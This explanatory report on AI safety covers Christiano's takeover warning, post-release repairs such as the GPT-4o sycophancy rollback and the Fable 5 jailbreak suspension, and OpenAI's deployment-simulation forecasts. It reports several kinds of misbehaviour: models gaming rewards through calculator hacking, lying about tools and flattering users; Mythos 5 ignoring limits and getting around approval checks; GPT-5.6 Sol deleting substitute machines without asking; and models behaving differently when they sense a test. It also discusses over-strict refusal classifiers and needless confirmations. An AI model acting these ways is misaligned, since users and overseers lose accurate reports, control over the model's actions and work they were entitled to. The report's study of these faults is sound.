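Christiano fears that the cheating could grow into a takeover. He helped invent RLHF, was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself. He warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" in the first of his Hinton Lectures, in Toronto on November 9, 2026, according to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He means a takeover in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what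 happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military.

His main reason is that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He considers the available fixes promising but partial. The incentive Cohen describes could then lead to a takeover, because a sufficiently capable model could secure its scores by taking control from the people who award them.

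Christiano also expects developers to have less time for corrections. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that AI has already sped up mathematics dramatically and that he thinks it could do the same for AI research. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds in two months, though he had little confidence in the data.

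Christiano said that any number he put on the risk would be a subjective opinion. He compared the odds to a coin flip if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes for much better odds because he does not expect them to go that fast, but he still called the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies. According to Infobae, he had estimated in September that the chance of a catastrophic loss of control was 4% within one year and 15% within three.

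His warning allows for signs of the danger to appear early, whereas the strictest version of the first-critical-try argument assumes that the danger will stay hidden until the end. He said that the past three to six months had brought roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something very bad happened. If he is right, developers are already getting early warnings, but they may not understand them in time, or their fixes may only teach the models to hide the problem.

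## Can a released model be repaired before its successor arrives?

A developer can usually limit a problem in a released model within hours or days, long before the next model is ready. But nearly all quick repairs leave the weights unchanged and instead act on things like a user's account, the instructions the model receives or the filter around it. The model therefore keeps the ability or tendency that caused the problem, which can recur if somebody gets past the repair.

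### From account bans to new models

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed ways for a developer to respond if a dangerous model got through its tests, which few people had written about at the time. The developer could restrict particular users, how often people use the model, its features or what it can be used for. As a last resort, the developer could shut the model down completely.

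They also borrowed the distinction between containment and remediation from cybersecurity. If someone is using a model to design a pathogen, closing the account contains the danger. Training the model not to give such help would remedy it, but they expected this to take longer because the developer has to experiment and then check that the repair has not caused new faults.

Experience since then gives a rough idea of how long each repair takes:

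| Repair | Usual time | What it can fix | What stays in the weights | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban accounts | Minutes for one known user, days for an organised group | Misuse by people the developer has identified | Everything | Attackers may return under other names |
| Change the system prompt | Hours | Tone and simple habits, often only in part | The habit itself | Alters harmless conversations too |
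| Limit tools or access | Hours, if the controls already exist | Harm that depends on a certain tool, heavy use or unvetted users | Everything | Customers' products may stop working |
| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day | Faults that the latest update introduced | Any older faults | Users lose the update's improvements |
| Retrain a classifier | Two weeks to two months | Requests and answers that it can learn to recognise | Everything | Blocks more harmless work if it becomes stricter |
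| Train the same model further | Weeks to months | Habits, including what the model refuses | Much of the underlying ability | May create new faults |
| Release a new model | Months, or a year for a new generation | Faults that come from training | Whatever the new training fails to remove | Greater abilities bring new risks |

A developer can ban a user quickly only after identifying them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that paying customers are easier to identify than people who reach the model through another company's app. The developer may also have a reason to delay a ban, since attackers who don't know that anyone is watching may reveal who they are and what they want.

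A developer can change a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model before each conversation, without any training, but the model may follow the new instructions imperfectly. Other methods fall between changing the prompt and retraining the model. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's plan at the launch of Fable 5 to hinder people who were using Fable 5 to build competing models. Besides changing prompts, Anthropic could use steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which typically trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic and did not intend to tell the affected users. A customer who got a poor answer would then be unable to tell whether the model or the hidden intervention caused it.

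Limiting access can be just as fast. A developer might cap the number of requests, stop the model from browsing the web, or reduce how much text it can consider at once. The disruption depends on how much people rely on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues noted that few other products depended on either by then, and they worried that companies would hesitate to withdraw models that many businesses relied on.

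Retraining a classifier takes longer because the developer first has to decide exactly what it should block. Fable 5 launched with a classifier that stopped almost all biology questions. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, asking experts for comments, producing new training examples and checking that the retrained version still caught dangerous requests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). With the new version, which Anthropic announced on August 7, Fable 5 handed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

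Filters block so much harmless work partly because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of those but also blocks 1% of harmless requests. Out of 10 million requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 dangerous ones along with about 100,000 harmless ones. A stricter setting might catch the last dangerous request, but it would also block ordinary work for thousands more people.

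Further training changes the weights themselves. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-4o received five major updates of this kind in ChatGPT within a year of its launch in May 2024. However, O'Brien and colleagues note that training with human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not directly remove its ability to produce them. Each round of training can also introduce a new fault.

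### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please people. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT praised virtually any idea and supported delusions. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about their mental health.

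The update's results on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned with its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of its release tests measured it. The company trusted the users' response over the experts' unease and later called this the wrong decision.

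OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but combined badly. One change used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and together the changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so it was unlikely to expose a model that had learned to earn them by flattery.

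By Sunday, the problem was clear from users' complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which it expected to reduce much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. The faulty version was gone about five days after the first users received it.

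OpenAI could act this quickly because it ran the model on its own computers and had a recent version with more balanced answers. A rollback would have achieved little if the older version had behaved the same way. The rollback also removed the update's intended improvements, including fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past conversations.

The rollback protected people who were using GPT-4o at the time, but later models needed better tests. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when it could not measure them precisely and users seemed happy. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before launch. OpenAI also learned how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which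 made flattery more dangerous than a year earlier.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Complaints from GPT-4o's users helped OpenAI find the fault. People who misuse a model try to avoid attention, so the developer has to find them by other means.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

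Each task the attackers gave Claude looked legitimate on its own, but their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. At its peak, the operation involved several actions a second, far more than people could have done by hand. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent. During that time it closed accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It did not publish when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long the attackers had gone unnoticed.

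Closing the accounts stopped the group from using them, but it could not recover stolen data. Anthropic also found evidence that the attackers had given other teams their access to some networks. These victims mainly needed to repair their own systems.

Anthropic improved its classifiers for hacking but gave no figures for the improvement. It also began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier and worked on new ways to investigate operations spread across many sources. Misuse of its models continued. The entry on the 2025 report in Malpedia, a catalogue of research on malicious software, also lists Anthropic's misuse report for September 2026, with more than 30 codes of the kind the company gives to groups that misuse its models. It isn't clear from the codes whether any of the same people had returned.

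Anthropic learned from the attack that harm can lie in how tasks fit together, which a test with one dangerous request at a time could not have shown. OpenAI learned much the same in 2026, when its long-running model got past controls that checked each action separately. Anthropic had expected models to get better at hacking, but it was struck by how quickly attackers had used those abilities on a large scale.

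It also learned that the model's mistakes had hindered the attackers. Claude frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. This obstacle was unintended, and a more reliable successor would weaken it.

### The suspension and return of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to make a repair that the company considered largely unnecessary. Within days of Fable 5's release on June 9, Amazon researchers found a way past its hacking safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

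At least five other companies contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said that at about 1 p.m. on June 12, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. That afternoon the company received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. By about 10 p.m. no customer could use either one.

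The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a developer with a list of approved users can keep serving them while it shuts out the rest. Mythos 5 later returned in this way, when the government approved it on June 26 for a set of American organisations. Fable 5 came back for the public five days later.

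Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. According to the harshest account, in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the workaround unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Officials also accused the company of brushing off their concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that the government had given the company no details and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

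Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, described the findings as a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company's later review added that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic then tried the same work on other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. Every model tested could produce the exploit code, including Anthropic's much less capable Haiku 4.5.

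Anthropic had also asked Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that Moussouris concluded the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model less useful for defence. She and about 100 other security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

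Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker might eventually have obtained by the same route, because Fable was more capable behind its safeguards than the other models. An administration official told Axios that this difference in capability was why the government did not regard the other models as national security threats. Politics may also have played a part. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic and asked whether objective security concerns were really driving the decision.

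The two sides also described the repair differently. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington within two days. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already fixed the problem, but that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged its changes inadequate. Anthropic did not mention a rejected fix in its account. It said that researchers at the Center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be strong in general and still fail to stop one known technique.

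On July 1, 19 days after the suspension, Fable 5 returned with a retrained classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That is a good result for such a short time, but a persistent attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts would not be independent, and Anthropic reports that the few answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. But the 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against a method that nobody had reported.

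The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive. Moussouris, who had warned that any repair would hurt defenders, criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" after the models returned.

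Anthropic later moved somewhat closer to her position. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, it announced that people could use Fable 5's successor to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. With this and other refinements, the company expected its hacking safeguards to interrupt programmers about 60% less often. Within months, Anthropic was allowing much of the kind of work that had led to the suspension.

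The dispute was harder to settle because nobody had an agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed a scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what people can do with existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
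- how easily somebody could find out about it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two points. It might score much higher on the last, since Anthropic officials had argued that the technique was relatively simple. A company and a government can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about how urgent a case is if they weigh the points differently. A common scale would make the source of that disagreement clear, though it would not remove it.

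The government had no settled procedure for withdrawing a released model either. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* criticises the White House for improvising and notes that allied countries lost access along with everyone else, though some were using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems. O'Brien and colleagues had advised developers to plan substitutes for such customers in advance, so that an emergency shutdown would not cause another emergency.

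### What has to wait for new weights

OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with all three cases without waiting for a new model. The problems that have to wait come from a model's training, appear in many different situations and have no distinctive features for a filter to recognise. Developers can train a classifier to recognise requests for help with hacking. But when a model tries to get around a restriction during an ordinary task, the user's request may contain nothing suspicious. A monitor may catch the action, but the developer has to change the weights to make the model less likely to try it.

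Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.1, has the same weights as Fable 5.1. It is significantly less likely than Mythos 5 to try to use resources outside its test environment when it can't complete its task otherwise. It is also less likely to ignore explicit limits, and it cheats less often in training. Customers got these improvements by moving to the new model, whereas the improved biology classifier had reached people still using Fable 5. Mythos 5.1 still sometimes gets around approval steps and the automated checks on its actions, and Anthropic acknowledges that its tests reveal less about very long tasks and groups of agents.

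A developer can train a released model further instead of waiting for its successor, as OpenAI did repeatedly with GPT-4o. But it then has to test the model again, and the change may break products that customers have built around the old behaviour. If a successor is only weeks away, the developer has good reason to make the correction there instead. Users of the current model are left with the fault until then, and the successor may have it too if the developer has not noticed or understood it. Calculator hacking, for example, persisted through several of OpenAI's releases.

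Waiting for the next model does not help much with dangerous abilities. Mythos 5.1 has stronger hacking skills than any earlier Anthropic release, because training a model to program better also tends to make it better at breaking into software. Defenders want those skills, so Anthropic has little reason to remove them from the weights. It has to rely on safeguards instead, and a gap in them can do more harm with each more capable model.

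### Copies beyond the developer's reach

Most of these repairs are possible only because the developer runs the model. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-source models from their framework because a developer largely cannot enforce restrictions on them. Someone with a copy of the weights needs no account that the developer could ban, and they can write their own system prompt, leave out the classifier and connect whatever tools they like. The developer can train the model further and publish a better version, but this helps only if people install it, and anyone who finds the fault useful can keep the old version.

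Such copies can also make other companies' models harder to protect. O'Brien and colleagues imagine that a powerful model leaks and people use it to devise attacks on a second company's model. The attacks get past that company's filters faster than its engineers can close the gaps, so it has to withdraw a model that had been safe until then. The company eventually obtains the leaked model and uses it to train better defences, but only after dangerous information has got out.

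A model's abilities can spread even if its weights never leak. In distillation, people collect a large number of a model's answers and train another model on them. Anthropic reports that people often do this on an industrial scale, through thousands of fake accounts, and that they can release the resulting model without adequate safeguards. Fable 5.1 has stronger protections against distillation, but neither those protections nor later repairs to the original model can affect existing copies.

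Suspending Fable 5 therefore did not fully remove the capability at issue. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone in a single evening, but the security professionals warned in their open letter, quoted by SC Media, that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. Nobody could switch those models off, and one of them, Kimi K2.7, could already find the flaws described in Amazon's report.

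## Can tests before release predict behaviour in real use?

A developer that finds a fault before release does not need to ban accounts, roll back the model or add an emergency classifier. But tests built from difficult prompts are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave for ordinary users. OpenAI has therefore begun testing new models on conversations that people have had with older ones, a method it calls deployment simulation. For one model, it also recorded forecasts and compared them with the model's behaviour after release, which provides some direct evidence of how well the method predicts behaviour in real use.

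### Replaying old conversations

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to plan a trip, gets an itinerary and then asks what the hotels will cost. To simulate the release of a new model, OpenAI deletes the old model's answer to the hotel question and everything after it, then has the new model answer. It does this for a large random sample of recent conversations, after removing details that could identify the user.

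An automated reviewer then searches the new answers for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour. For each kind already on the list, an AI grader labels every answer, and the share it flags becomes the forecast. If OpenAI releases the model, it runs the same graders on production traffic and compares the share they flag with the forecast. Unlike most safety test scores, a forecast of 20 cases per 100,000 answers can prove wrong once the model is in use, and the developer can then try to find out why.

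The simulation covers only one answer per conversation, so the user never reacts to the new model's answer. Williams and colleagues, who developed the method at OpenAI, tried simulating several turns in early experiments but saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

The researchers studied four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others involved the model misleading the user, for example by inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work it had not done. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, other companies' software, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent)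 and conversations with attached files, so their main results are about ordinary chat.

The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance. After the model's release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026, the day before any of its members looked at the real rates. For the earlier models, the team worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

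### How good the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model mainly wants to know which faults will become more common. OpenAI's usual guide is a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the difficult prompts. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour studied, including those for which OpenAI had no difficult prompts, simulation was right 84% of the time.

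The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 13 cases, but some of the misses have a clear explanation. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. All four models passed every extremism prompt, so the results could not show a change, even though the rate in real use varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 answers. Simulation missed only the rise in sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, which the difficult prompts also missed.

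The predicted rates were also fairly close to the real ones. Across 60 combinations of model and fault, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7.

However, the correlation overstates how well the method works. Some faults are far more common than others in every release, so forecasts based only on last year's rates would also correlate well with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues therefore compared their forecasts with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The forecasts were more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 faults, but they were no more accurate on average because some of their errors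 were very large.

These seven forecasts show the range, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
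| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling in lies about tools almost exactly, while a simple guess that nothing would change would have missed it. For invented facts, the simple guess would have been much closer. In general, the simulation did better when a rate changed a lot. It came closer than the simple guess for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about the large changes, but they can't tell before release which faults those will be, so they also have to deal with the simulation's false alarms.

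The evidence that simulation estimates rates better than difficult prompts do is weaker than the results on direction suggest. Simulation led in the forecasts made before GPT-5.4's release, but if neither method were better, a lead at least that large would still occur by chance 13% of the time. With the revised forecasts and a corrected analysis, that probability fell to about 5%. Williams and colleagues do not treat the revised result as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results, although one correction had improved the difficult prompts' estimates.

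Prediction is difficult partly because the true rates keep changing. For a typical fault, the rate varied more from week to week under the same model than between one model and the next, perhaps because OpenAI was also changing the system prompt and other settings. The researchers had used conversations from a long period to get more variety, but they now think the most recent ones might predict better.

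### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a fault OpenAI already knew about, in which the model does arithmetic in its web browsing tool while appearing to run a search. A user may then think the answer comes from a web source when the model only calculated it. This mild form of reward hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, in November 2025, and was the most common misaligned behaviour OpenAI measured in that model.

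It was also the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period they studied. Their automated review could have caught it, but one success with a fairly common fault doesn't show how well the review would find rare or subtle ones.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In a sample of 700,000 answers, the predicted rate would give about 12 cases and the actual rate nearly 250.

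To find out why the forecast was wrong, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, apart from random variation, but theirs did not. They then compared this replay with the original forecast, which had used conversations from GPT-5.2, and found that the choice of conversations mattered much less. The errors came mainly from the model behaving differently in the simulation than in the product, not from users suddenly asking for different things. With a perfectly realistic simulated environment, the largest error for any fault would have been about 2.5-fold.

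Williams and colleagues suspect that the main reason was that they ran the simulated model through different software from the system that serves ChatGPT's users. They say they have since fixed this. The explanation is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic, whereas they could not remove an error caused by unpredictable users. The late discovery is still a warning, because nobody knew the size of the error until the model was in use.

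The forecast failed at the step of the correction loop where the developer checks whether a fault is gone. Anyone relying on it would have concluded that calculator hacking had nearly disappeared, when it had become three times as common as in GPT-5.2. Users were still encountering the fault four months and several releases after it first appeared, even though OpenAI had a name for it and a grader that could count it.

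OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports no calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that release. The simulation had improved by then, with a median error of 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations. But a low median error is weak evidence about any one fault, and an earlier version of the same method had badly underestimated calculator hacking. Only a count from real use could show whether the fault had gone.

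OpenAI had no such count to report for its previous forecasts either. It had changed the simulation so much since GPT-5.5 that it could not fairly compare its predictions for that model with the real rates. The company promised to prioritise such checks. When developers release models every few weeks, they face constant pressure to improve the test between releases, and each improvement makes the previous forecast harder to check.

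### Whether the model can tell

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asked whether each was real or a test. It correctly labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because a user was trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. It labelled almost the same share of simulated conversations as tests, 5.1%.

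A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so the researchers also searched its written reasoning. In tests designed to reveal misalignment, GPT-5.2 wrote that somebody was testing its alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real traffic. The researchers also looked for metagaming, a broader category that includes any reasoning about how somebody might be grading or monitoring the model. This occurred in 62% to 76% of the test runs and 0.12% of real traffic. On all these measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

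OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), written with Apollo Research, explains why this kind of reasoning is a problem even outside tests. A model that behaves well because it expects somebody to check its work may behave badly when it believes nobody will. This reasoning can also become more common without anyone intending it. The share of alignment tests in which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% while it was being trained to be more capable, before any safety training.

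Outside researchers have found that other companies' models can recognise tests too. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of tests and real use and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. If that trend continues, traditional tests will become less informative.

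The same study found a flaw in replayed conversations. Models judged conversations written by some models, particularly Claude, to be more realistic than others, even when another model had rewritten up to the last nine messages. The earlier messages still carried the first model's style. This should matter less to OpenAI, which continues conversations that its own models began, than to an outsider testing a rival's model on ChatGPT conversations. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same family of models where possible.

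Developers can also use real traffic to check whether their ordinary tests are realistic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentioned being tested in safety evaluations and in real use. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak. The developers thought this might be good, since a model that recognises an attack can better resist it.

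Some tests will look like tests no matter how carefully people build them. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it examines arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not give to models yet. A model that knew enough about its own situation could reasonably suspect that such a task was a test. Replaying real conversations would not solve this problem, because there are none of that kind.

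### Simulating an agent's tools

Developers can safely replay a chatbot's answer because it is only text. But an agent may run hundreds of commands during a task, editing files, searching the web and sending messages, and each result affects what it does next. Letting an untested agent use real systems could cause the damage the test was supposed to predict, but an agent cut off from those systems may behave differently than it would in real use.

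Williams and colleagues had a second AI model play the part of the tools. When the agent ran a command, the second model invented a plausible result. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own staff, and gave the simulator four aids:

- the record of the original session, so that it could repeat a result if the agent ran the same command
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could really run commands that needed nothing from outside
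- a database of past commands and their results
- access to network services that let it read information but not change anything

To measure how realistic the simulations were, researchers showed another model the real and simulated versions of the same session and asked which was real. The model picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

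There is some evidence that simulations can predict how a model behaves in real use. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past sessions, the rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones. OpenAI later simulated its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. When the company monitored actual internal use, it saw increases of similar size. In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it substituted three others without asking, and unsaved work may have been lost.

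That result was useful but not purely a forecast, because some of the sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol that staff were already using. The simulation had also become a little less convincing, with the judge choosing the simulated version 42% of the time. OpenAI cautions that internal sessions are a poor direct measure of how safe the model will be for customers, who use it differently. OpenAI has continued to use the method, including for GPT-6 Astra.

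Even a perfect simulation of real use can miss safety problems if the system reviewing the results doesn't flag them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that its monitor gave a serious rating to 97.6% of real sessions that staff had labelled as serious. To test how the monitor would handle a new kind of misbehaviour, the company removed the relevant kind from its instructions. Fewer than half of the serious cases then got a serious rating, although 95% were rated either serious or one level below. Since staff mainly reviewed cases with the top two ratings, they could easily have missed a new kind of failure. OpenAI was working on ways to bring unusual cases with lower ratings to their attention.

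Companies that build products on these models can also run simulations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents before releasing them to customers. Nubank can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, using invented responses in place of any tool call that would change a customer's records. These tests have caught failed tool calls and a wrongly configured server. Nubank uses the simulations to screen out bad versions, then tests the remaining ones with real customers because it does not expect a simulation to reproduce real use perfectly.

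Another approach combines realistic surroundings with a deliberately difficult task. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tests models inside the real software that agents run in, whereas earlier work used imitations. It also describes LURE, a method that replays a real agent's session and adds a test request at the end. Researchers can use such a test to examine a danger that ordinary users rarely create, but not to find out how often it will arise.

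### Audits by outsiders

OpenAI's forecasts depend on private conversations that it cannot simply give to outside auditors. Researchers can instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users were offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts of fault rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is therefore useful as a rough check on a company's claims, but not accurate enough to detect a small deterioration from one model to the next.

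Old conversations can reveal new faults. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat conversations about as often as it did in real use. An outsider with access to the model and a suitable grader could therefore have found the fault. But for six kinds of misbehaviour closely tied to agents' work, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting, so they bear little resemblance to a coding agent's work.

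Outsiders also lack access to most models' full reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour in Williams and colleagues' WildChat test rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this could have been chance. The effect was much larger for some faults. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors in estimating how often models concealed their uncertainty roughly tripled without the reasoning, probably because a grader who sees only a confident answer cannot tell whether the model had doubts.

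A public collection also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts, then had GPT-5.4 look for any behaviour it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for creating artificial high-stakes tests, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. This could mean that behaviour in ordinary conversations helps predict behaviour when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, in which case neither ranking would be much use for predicting the worst failures. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have been too lenient with other OpenAI models.

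### Where replay does not help

Deployment simulation works best for faults that are common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a way to measure some rare failures without an enormous sample. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more readily. They collect answers from the unsafe version, then weight each harmful one by

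(probability that the original model gives this answer) / (probability that the unsafe version gives it)

Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely as the original model to give each of those 50. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A direct sample of 500 answers from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer.

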